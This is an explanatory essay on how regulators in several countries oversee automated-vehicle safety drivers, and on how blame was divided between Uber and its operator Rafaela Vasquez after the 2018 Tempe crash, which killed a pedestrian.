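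In 2021, NHTSA ordered companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving systems, and it relaxed some of the terms in 2025. The order sets no standard for safety drivers' training or attention. The reports help the regulator notice a pattern of collisions, but they won't show that a driver looked at a phone for an hour without crashing.

States regulate drivers, and their rules on testing automated vehicles vary widely. Sumwalt told the Senate in 2019 that 21 states had none. Less than three weeks before the Tempe crash, Arizona's governor signed an order requiring companies to send the state a statement of compliance if they tested cars with nobody inside. They did not have to send anything if there was a person in the car, evidently because the state assumed that a safety driver made the trial safe. The NTSB recommended that states require companies to submit a plan for dealing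 with inattentive operators, and have experts evaluate the plan before issuing a permit.

Britain relies on a code of practice for trials, which accompanies BSI standards. Under the code, a driver or operator should be ready, able and willing to take control, and the trial organisation is responsible for training that person and keeping them alert. Organisations should also write a safety case and publish a shortened version. The code is not law, but a court may consider a failure to follow it. No official has to watch any footage before or during a trial, so the public mostly relies on the organisation's own account.

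China's national rules of 2021, which city authorities administer, are more prescriptive. The testing company has to train the driver, who must monitor the car and its surroundings and be ready to take over. The car must also keep data from at least 90 seconds before a crash or failure, including video of the driver. This is sensible because it prevents arguments about where the driver was looking, but it is more useful to investigators than to supervisors. In Tempe, the 90-second minimum would have preserved the operator's last glances but not the 26.5-second look more than 20 minutes earlier.

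### California's rules and the Pony.ai permit

California's 2018 rules required test drivers to have three years' experience and a nearly clean driving record, and to complete the company's training course. The course had to include practice in recovering from hazardous situations, and the company sent an outline of it to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Drivers also had to actively monitor the car and be able to take over immediately. The DMV could check a driver's record and read the course outline, but it had no comparable way to check whether drivers were monitoring the car.

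In May 2022, the DMV revoked Pony.ai's permit to test with safety drivers, saying that the Chinese-American robotaxi developer had failed to monitor their driving records. Officials had found numerous violations on the records of active drivers while reviewing the company's application to renew the permit. Pony.ai had already lost permission to test without drivers after one of its cars hit a road divider and a sign in October 2021.

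The case is evidence that Pony.ai's oversight was poor, since driving records are about the easiest thing for a company to check, but it doesn't show that the company's drivers failed to watch the road. People who speed in their own cars may well be riskier at work, but people with acceptable records can still get bored, and the operator in Tempe had a record that met Uber's standards. A regulator that checks only driving records will catch careless companies but won't notice when an otherwise careful company has designed the job badly.

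The rules that the California DMV adopted in April 2026 give it a better opportunity to check on safety drivers. Land Line's *California DMVs adopt new AV rules* reports that a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles. *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* (Fredly, 2026) adds that companies must provide "a structured safety case" for the vehicle's hardware, software and operations. The behaviour of safety drivers is surely part of operations, so the DMV could ask for measurements that show whether drivers are attentive. It might also accept a description of the training course, depending largely on what the officials who read the safety cases decide to ask.

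The rules also set a minimum distance for each stage: 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 miles for heavy trucks. FreightWaves' *Autonomous truck gold rush or California dreaming?* adds that trucks must cover 100,000 of those miles in California. A fleet of 40 cars that each drive 100 miles a day would reach 50,000 miles in less than a fortnight, so the minimum is not much of an obstacle for a large developer. The truck minimum is more demanding. At 50 mph, 500,000 miles takes 10,000 hours, probably many of them on motorways where little happens, which may cause the inattention that supervision is supposed to prevent.

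A mileage requirement counts miles supervised by a sleepy driver the same as miles supervised by an alert one. The DMV could improve it at little expense by asking companies to report, for the same miles, what share of randomly sampled video showed the driver watching the road. It could also supply a common definition of looking away, since companies could rightly object that the figures would be misleading without one. The DMV could then compare both how far developers drive their cars and how well they supervise them.

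The Teamsters, a union that represents lorry drivers, have sued the California DMV over the provisions in the new rules that let companies seek permits for driverless heavy trucks, according to CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules*. If the union wins, heavy trucks could have safety drivers for longer, and companies would need to keep checking on them.

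## Who is held responsible when a safety driver stops watching

Arizona prosecutors declined to charge Uber over the Tempe crash, but its operator, Rafaela Vasquez, eventually pleaded guilty. Her case never went to trial, so no jury weighed the arguments about how much responsibility she and Uber each bore.

### From the crash to the plea

Uber settled with the family of the pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, shortly after the crash. WAMC's *Uber Not Criminally Liable In Death Of Woman Hit By Self-Driving Car* (2019) reports that her husband and daughter also sued the city of Tempe, saying a brick path near the site encouraged people to cross there. The city later removed the path.

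Tempe is in Maricopa County, which had earlier taken part in a public safety campaign with Uber. According to Jones Day's *Arizona County Attorney Finds Uber Not Criminally Responsible In Autonomous Vehicle Crash* (2019), the county passed the case to Yavapai County to avoid a potential conflict of interest. On 4 March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, Sheila Sullivan Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She recommended that experts analyse the collision video to establish what the driver would or should have seen.

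Polk's decision covered only the corporation, so prosecutors could still have charged individual managers or employees. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, said her letter "doesn't exonerate Uber" and doubted that it was much of a guide to developers' liability in future cases, WAMC reported.

Maricopa County, which had given up the case because of its ties to Uber, then took over the case against Vasquez, an Uber employee. A grand jury indicted her in August 2020 for negligent homicide, and she pleaded not guilty the following month, according to DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020).

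On 28 July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her lawyers had asked for six months of unsupervised probation. She was convicted of an "undesignated" felony, which could become a misdemeanour if she completed her probation, according to Transport Topics' *Backup Driver in Autonomous Uber Death Pleads Guilty*. The Maricopa County Attorney, Rachel Mitchell, called the sentence appropriate given the "mitigating and aggravating factors", according to Gizmodo's *Human Pleads Guilty in First Ever Self-Driving Pedestrian Death*.

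To convict Vasquez of negligent homicide, prosecutors would have had to prove that her criminal negligence caused Herzberg's death. In Arizona, endangerment means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, even if no harm follows. Her plea to endangerment therefore did not establish whether an attentive operator would have prevented the death.

### Which phone she was looking at

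Both sides agreed that Vasquez's personal phone was streaming *The Voice*, a television talent show, during the drive. Her lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, denied in *Defendant's Motion to Remand for a New Determination of Probable Cause* that she was watching it. They wrote that the phone was on the passenger seat, playing the sound through the car's Bluetooth system. According to the motion, she was looking down at her work phone, near her right knee, to follow messages from headquarters on Slack, a workplace messaging app.

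The NTSB concluded that the safety driver's personal phone had distracted her. Its evidence included the streaming records and footage of her putting a phone at the bottom of the centre console. The records show what her personal phone was playing but not where it was. Kratter and Morrison wrote that the phone in the footage had a black case and that police had found the streaming app only on her gold phone. They added that the camera showed her picking up the gold phone after the crash, apparently from the passenger seat, to make calls.

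In *Demand For Dismissal*, a later letter to prosecutors, Kratter and Morrison (2022) objected to a Tempe detective's grand jury testimony that Vasquez looked towards her right knee at least 166 times and sometimes smiled or laughed while doing so. This behaviour is consistent with either watching a programme or listening to one. Prosecutors replied that she could present her "alternative account" at trial. According to her lawyers, the prosecutors never explained how she could have watched the programme on a phone that did not have the app.

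Vasquez's account is also open to doubt. She had earlier told investigators that she did not use her phones before the crash, according to the Canadian radio station CKOM. In their argument about the phones, her lawyers cited no messages that had arrived during the drive, and said they believed the software police used to examine the phones could not detect Slack messages. Uber's Slack records might have settled the question. Her account would be convincing if messages had arrived shortly before many of the 166 looks, but not if only a few had arrived all evening.

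Despite its phone ban, Uber asked drivers to keep their phones at hand to check for messages, according to newmobility.news' *Driver convicted for deadly accident in Uber’s self-driving car* (2023). Kratter and Morrison claimed that Uber required drivers to follow Slack in real time and reprimanded those who did not respond promptly. If so, Uber was in effect telling drivers to look away from the road while the car was moving, and its phone ban was far from clear.

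The claim is plausible because someone had to keep in touch with the base after Uber removed the second operator. But Uber's written policy allowed only mounted devices, and the phone near her knee was apparently not mounted. Her lawyers also wrote that Uber encouraged operators to listen to podcasts, audiobooks or shows to prevent complacency. That would not have permitted operators to watch a show, since listening leaves the eyes free and watching does not.

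Vasquez was looking away from the road even by her own account. She admitted that checking Slack was reckless, newmobility.news reported. Which phone she was looking at matters more for judging Uber than for judging her, because watching television would have been her own choice, while checking messages may have been part of her job.

### Why "probable cause" does not mean guilt

The NTSB determines the "probable cause" of an accident to help prevent similar ones. A grand jury uses the same term when it decides whether there is enough evidence to charge someone. Neither finding establishes guilt, which the defendant has to admit or prosecutors have to prove beyond reasonable doubt.

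Under federal rules, the NTSB does not investigate accidents to determine anyone's rights or liabilities. Federal law also bars the use of its accident reports as evidence in a civil action for damages. A family suing a developer would therefore have to prove its case with other evidence, even if the NTSB had already criticised the company.

Kratter and Morrison explained these limits but then treated the NTSB's 19 findings as a ranking of blame. They argued that Vasquez's conduct "barely cracked NTSB's top ten concerns" because it came ninth and tenth. The list was clearly not in order of blame, because its second finding was that the emergency services had responded adequately.

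Green criticised how the NTSB separated the probable cause from the contributing factors. He argued that accident investigators tend to name a person at the "sharp end", such as a pilot or driver, who had the last chance to prevent an accident, and give less weight to the "blunt end", the organisations that set up the work. He cited a 2009 review of 27 NTSB accident investigations, in which the agency named a human cause in 26. He also found the NTSB inconsistent. The pedestrian's crossing and the software's failure to recognise her also came just before the impact, but the NTSB listed the crossing as a contributing factor and left the software's failure out of its statement of cause.

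This criticism is persuasive about the labels. A reader who sees only the probable cause learns what the operator did wrong but not what Uber did. The labels can also change. According to Green, the NTSB first named the pilots' behaviour as the probable cause of a 1978 mid-air collision over San Diego, but ten years later it issued a new report accepting a dissenter's view that air traffic control was at fault.

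But the NTSB also included Uber's safety culture in its formal statement of what caused the Tempe collision, and Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car*.

Green also argued, less convincingly, that Vasquez's looking away made no difference, because very few people supervising such a car would have avoided Herzberg even while watching the road. The police calculated that a driver who first saw Herzberg from 143 feet away and took 1.25 seconds to react would have hit her at 12 mph. Kratter and Morrison used this figure to argue that an alert driver could still have hit her. But Vasquez's car hit her at 39 mph, and the lawyers also pointed out that the grand jury had heard no evidence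 that a collision at 12 mph would be fatal. An attentive operator might therefore have saved Herzberg's life even without avoiding the collision. If the same driver had first seen her from 243 feet, the NTSB's sighting distance, the car would have stopped about 95 feet short of her.

### The case against the operator

Prosecutor Tiffany Brady told the judge that Vasquez "had one job and one job only", which was to keep her eyes on the road. Uber had trained her, and she knew about the phone ban. She looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving, so one can hold her responsible without expecting perfect attention.

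Criminal negligence requires a gross deviation from the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. Vasquez's lawyers, Kratter and Morrison, relied mainly on this standard. They argued that the grand jury should have compared her with someone else supervising an automated car rather than with an ordinary driver, and that her distraction could not be a gross deviation because the NTSB had called it a typical effect of automation complacency.

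They were right that Vasquez should be compared with someone doing the same job. But typical behavior is not always reasonable. If most drivers speed past a school, each of them is still driving carelessly. Complacency also affects people differently, and some participants in the experiments kept watching the road throughout. Evidence of how Uber's other operators behaved could have helped a jury judge how far Vasquez had departed from reasonable care, but it could not have excused her by itself.

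### The case against the company and the "moral crumple zone"

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had limited control over it. The term compares the human operator, who protects the technology and the company behind it, to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

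The description fits the Tempe prosecution in one important way. Uber had removed several safeguards, but Vasquez was the only person prosecutors charged.

Soon after the crash, a technical programme manager at Uber told the police that he thought the operator might bear some responsibility but feared she would take too much of the blame. According to Kratter and Morrison's summary of the recorded 48-minute call, he said he had emailed his superiors two years earlier with ways to prevent inattention, and that Uber had rejected them because of concerns about perception. He also said that other operators had fallen asleep. According to the summary, Bosch, which made the steering system, had required an alert for drivers who took their hands off the wheel, which Uber built and then removed.

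Vasquez's lawyers chose what to include in this summary, so it is weaker evidence than the recording would be. If the summary is accurate, Uber did more than overlook a predictable problem, because one of its own managers had warned it about inattention and it had given up an existing safeguard.

Kratter and Morrison also claimed that Uber had told operators that Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking were always on, when they were off. If so, Vasquez had reason to think the car had a backup that it lacked. She would still have had to watch the road, but Uber would have misled her about how much depended on her.

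In other ways, the term "moral crumple zone" fits less well. Vasquez had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and probably enough time to use them. Uber also faced consequences, since Arizona's governor banned it from testing there and it settled with Herzberg's family. Elish's term helps explain why blame can fall on the operator, but it does not show that the operator did nothing wrong.

### Whether the blame has to be divided

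A driver may still be to blame for a lapse that the company could have foreseen, just as a thief is guilty even if a shop could expect theft because it left its stockroom unlocked. It matters more whether the driver chose to act as they did. A driver who props up a phone to watch a programme has made a choice, but one who dozes off alone on a night shift may not have, unless they knew they were too tired to drive. The company has a duty to guard against both lapses because it can foresee them.

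A clear rule does not relieve the company of responsibility either. Suppose a factory puts up a sign telling workers to keep their hands out of a press, learns that some ignore it and then removes the guard. The factory did not permit the behaviour, but it is still responsible for removing the guard. Uber similarly knew that operators were breaking its phone rule and removed the second person from the car. Its rule is a good answer to the accusation that it allowed phone use, provided the company did not also require operators to read messages, but a poor answer to the accusation that it left one unsupervised person to prevent collisions.

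Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and probably also if Uber had left Volvo's automatic braking on. Blaming Uber more for turning it off does not reduce Vasquez's responsibility for not watching.

A court weighs the driver's responsibility against the company's when it chooses a sentence or divides damages. At Vasquez's sentencing, her lawyer Albert Morrison argued that Uber should share the blame, because once it sent her out alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when". The company's failings could reasonably count in favour of a lighter sentence without making her innocent.

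According to Kratter and Morrison, the detective investigating the crash relied on Uber's senior managers, not its engineers, to explain the technology. The managers had an interest in the outcome. Uber's decisions were also spread over months of meetings and emails, while a camera had recorded every time Vasquez looked down. Police investigating a crash like this need independent engineers and access to the company's internal messages, or they will find the driver's mistakes much more easily than the company's.

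### What other safety drivers can expect

The Tempe case is a limited guide to future ones because it ended in a plea agreement, and no appeal court ruled on the arguments. In a later case, a private motorist was using Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system, when the car ran a red light in California in December 2019 and hit another car, killing two people. Prosecutors charged the driver with vehicular manslaughter in 2022. Transport Topics reported that this was believed to be the first felony case against someone using a partially automated driving system.

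In both cases, prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel although software was controlling the car. Unlike Vasquez, the Tesla driver had no employer choosing the route, hours and crew size. Safety drivers therefore have a stronger argument that someone else shares the blame, though Vasquez was still convicted.

In US civil cases, employers normally have to pay for harm that their employees negligently cause at work, so an injured person can usually claim against the company even if the driver was at fault. Arizona's requirements at the time of the crash also put the financial burden on the developer. According to Kratter and Morrison, the state required the operator to have a driving licence and Uber to prove that it could pay for any damage.

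An employer cannot take over a driver's criminal liability in the same way. But it could agree in the employment contract to pay for the driver's legal defence, and promise not to punish drivers for ignoring messages while the car is moving. The NTSB reported that Vasquez had signed documents setting out her duties to Uber. A safety driver whose supervisor expects quick replies on Slack would be wise to get written permission to wait until the car has stopped before replying, because a judge may not accept a work message as a reason for looking away.
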